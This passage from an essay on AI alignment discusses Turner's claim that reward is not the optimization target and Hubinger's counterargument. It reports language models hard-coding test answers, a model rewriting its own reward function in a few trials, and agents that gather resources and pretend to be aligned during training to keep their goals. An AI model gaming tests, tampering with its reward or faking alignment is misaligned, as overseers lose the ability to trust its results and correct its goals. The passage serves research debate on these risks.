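As evidence, Turner points out that nobody has managed to write a safe objective even for a task as small as duplicating one strawberry and doing nothing else. He also argues that people didn't adopt the brain's reward signal as their goal, but came to care about friends and interests that happened to go along with it. The first point supports his view only weakly, because people would also keep failing if alignment were simply hard, and he acknowledges that it looks that way at first. The second point relies on evidence from only one species.

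In a 2023 note, Turner limited *Reward is not the optimization target* to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. *2025-era “reward hacking” does not show that reward is the optimization target* later withdrew one of that essay's arguments. Turner had argued that an agent won't know about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it until other goals have formed. But a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now thinks an agent is more likely to pursue reward for its own sake than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce such an agent spontaneously.

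He defends the rest by separating two things that people call reward hacking. One is finding a solution that the designer didn't intend, such as hard-coding the answers to a test, which language models often do. The other is pursuing the reward signal itself. When Anthropic gradually nudged a model towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Even if this defence is right, the content of the reward could still matter. A model that hard-codes answers may not be seeking reward at all, but training still strengthened that habit because it scored well. One commenter on the essay argued that the evidence so far counts against pure reward-seekers but supports the idea that reinforcement learning could make capable models seek whatever helps them through training. Such a model would cause many of the same problems as a pure reward-seeker.

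Hubinger's 2025 essay gives the most detailed version of this reply. Training an agent to run a business for years, for example, rewards gathering resources and influence. Enough training on such tasks would select for agents that pursue long-term goals, and most such agents would have a reason to behave well during training to keep those goals. At the start of 2024, he put the chance of this becoming a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25%. In November 2025, he still found it the most concerning of the threats he had listed, although developers had done little training of this kind and the problem had hardly appeared.

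In Hubinger's argument, agents that grab resources earn more reward at first, so training favours them over agents the designer would prefer. Once an agent is pretending to be aligned, it earns exactly as much as an agent that really is aligned, and the reward has no further influence on its goals. Turner's description of reward as a chisel that shapes the network fits this second stage well, because the result then depends on the order of updates and on what the network already contains. It is much less reassuring about the first stage, when the reward favours the wrong agents.

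Suppose a designer uses a reward for reaching red things to train an agent to go to doors, and the agent learns to do so. If even a few training mazes have a blue door and a red lamp, an agent that goes to red things earns slightly more reward than one that goes to doors. Training for longer or with a better algorithm may therefore turn the agent the designer wanted into one that goes to red lamps.
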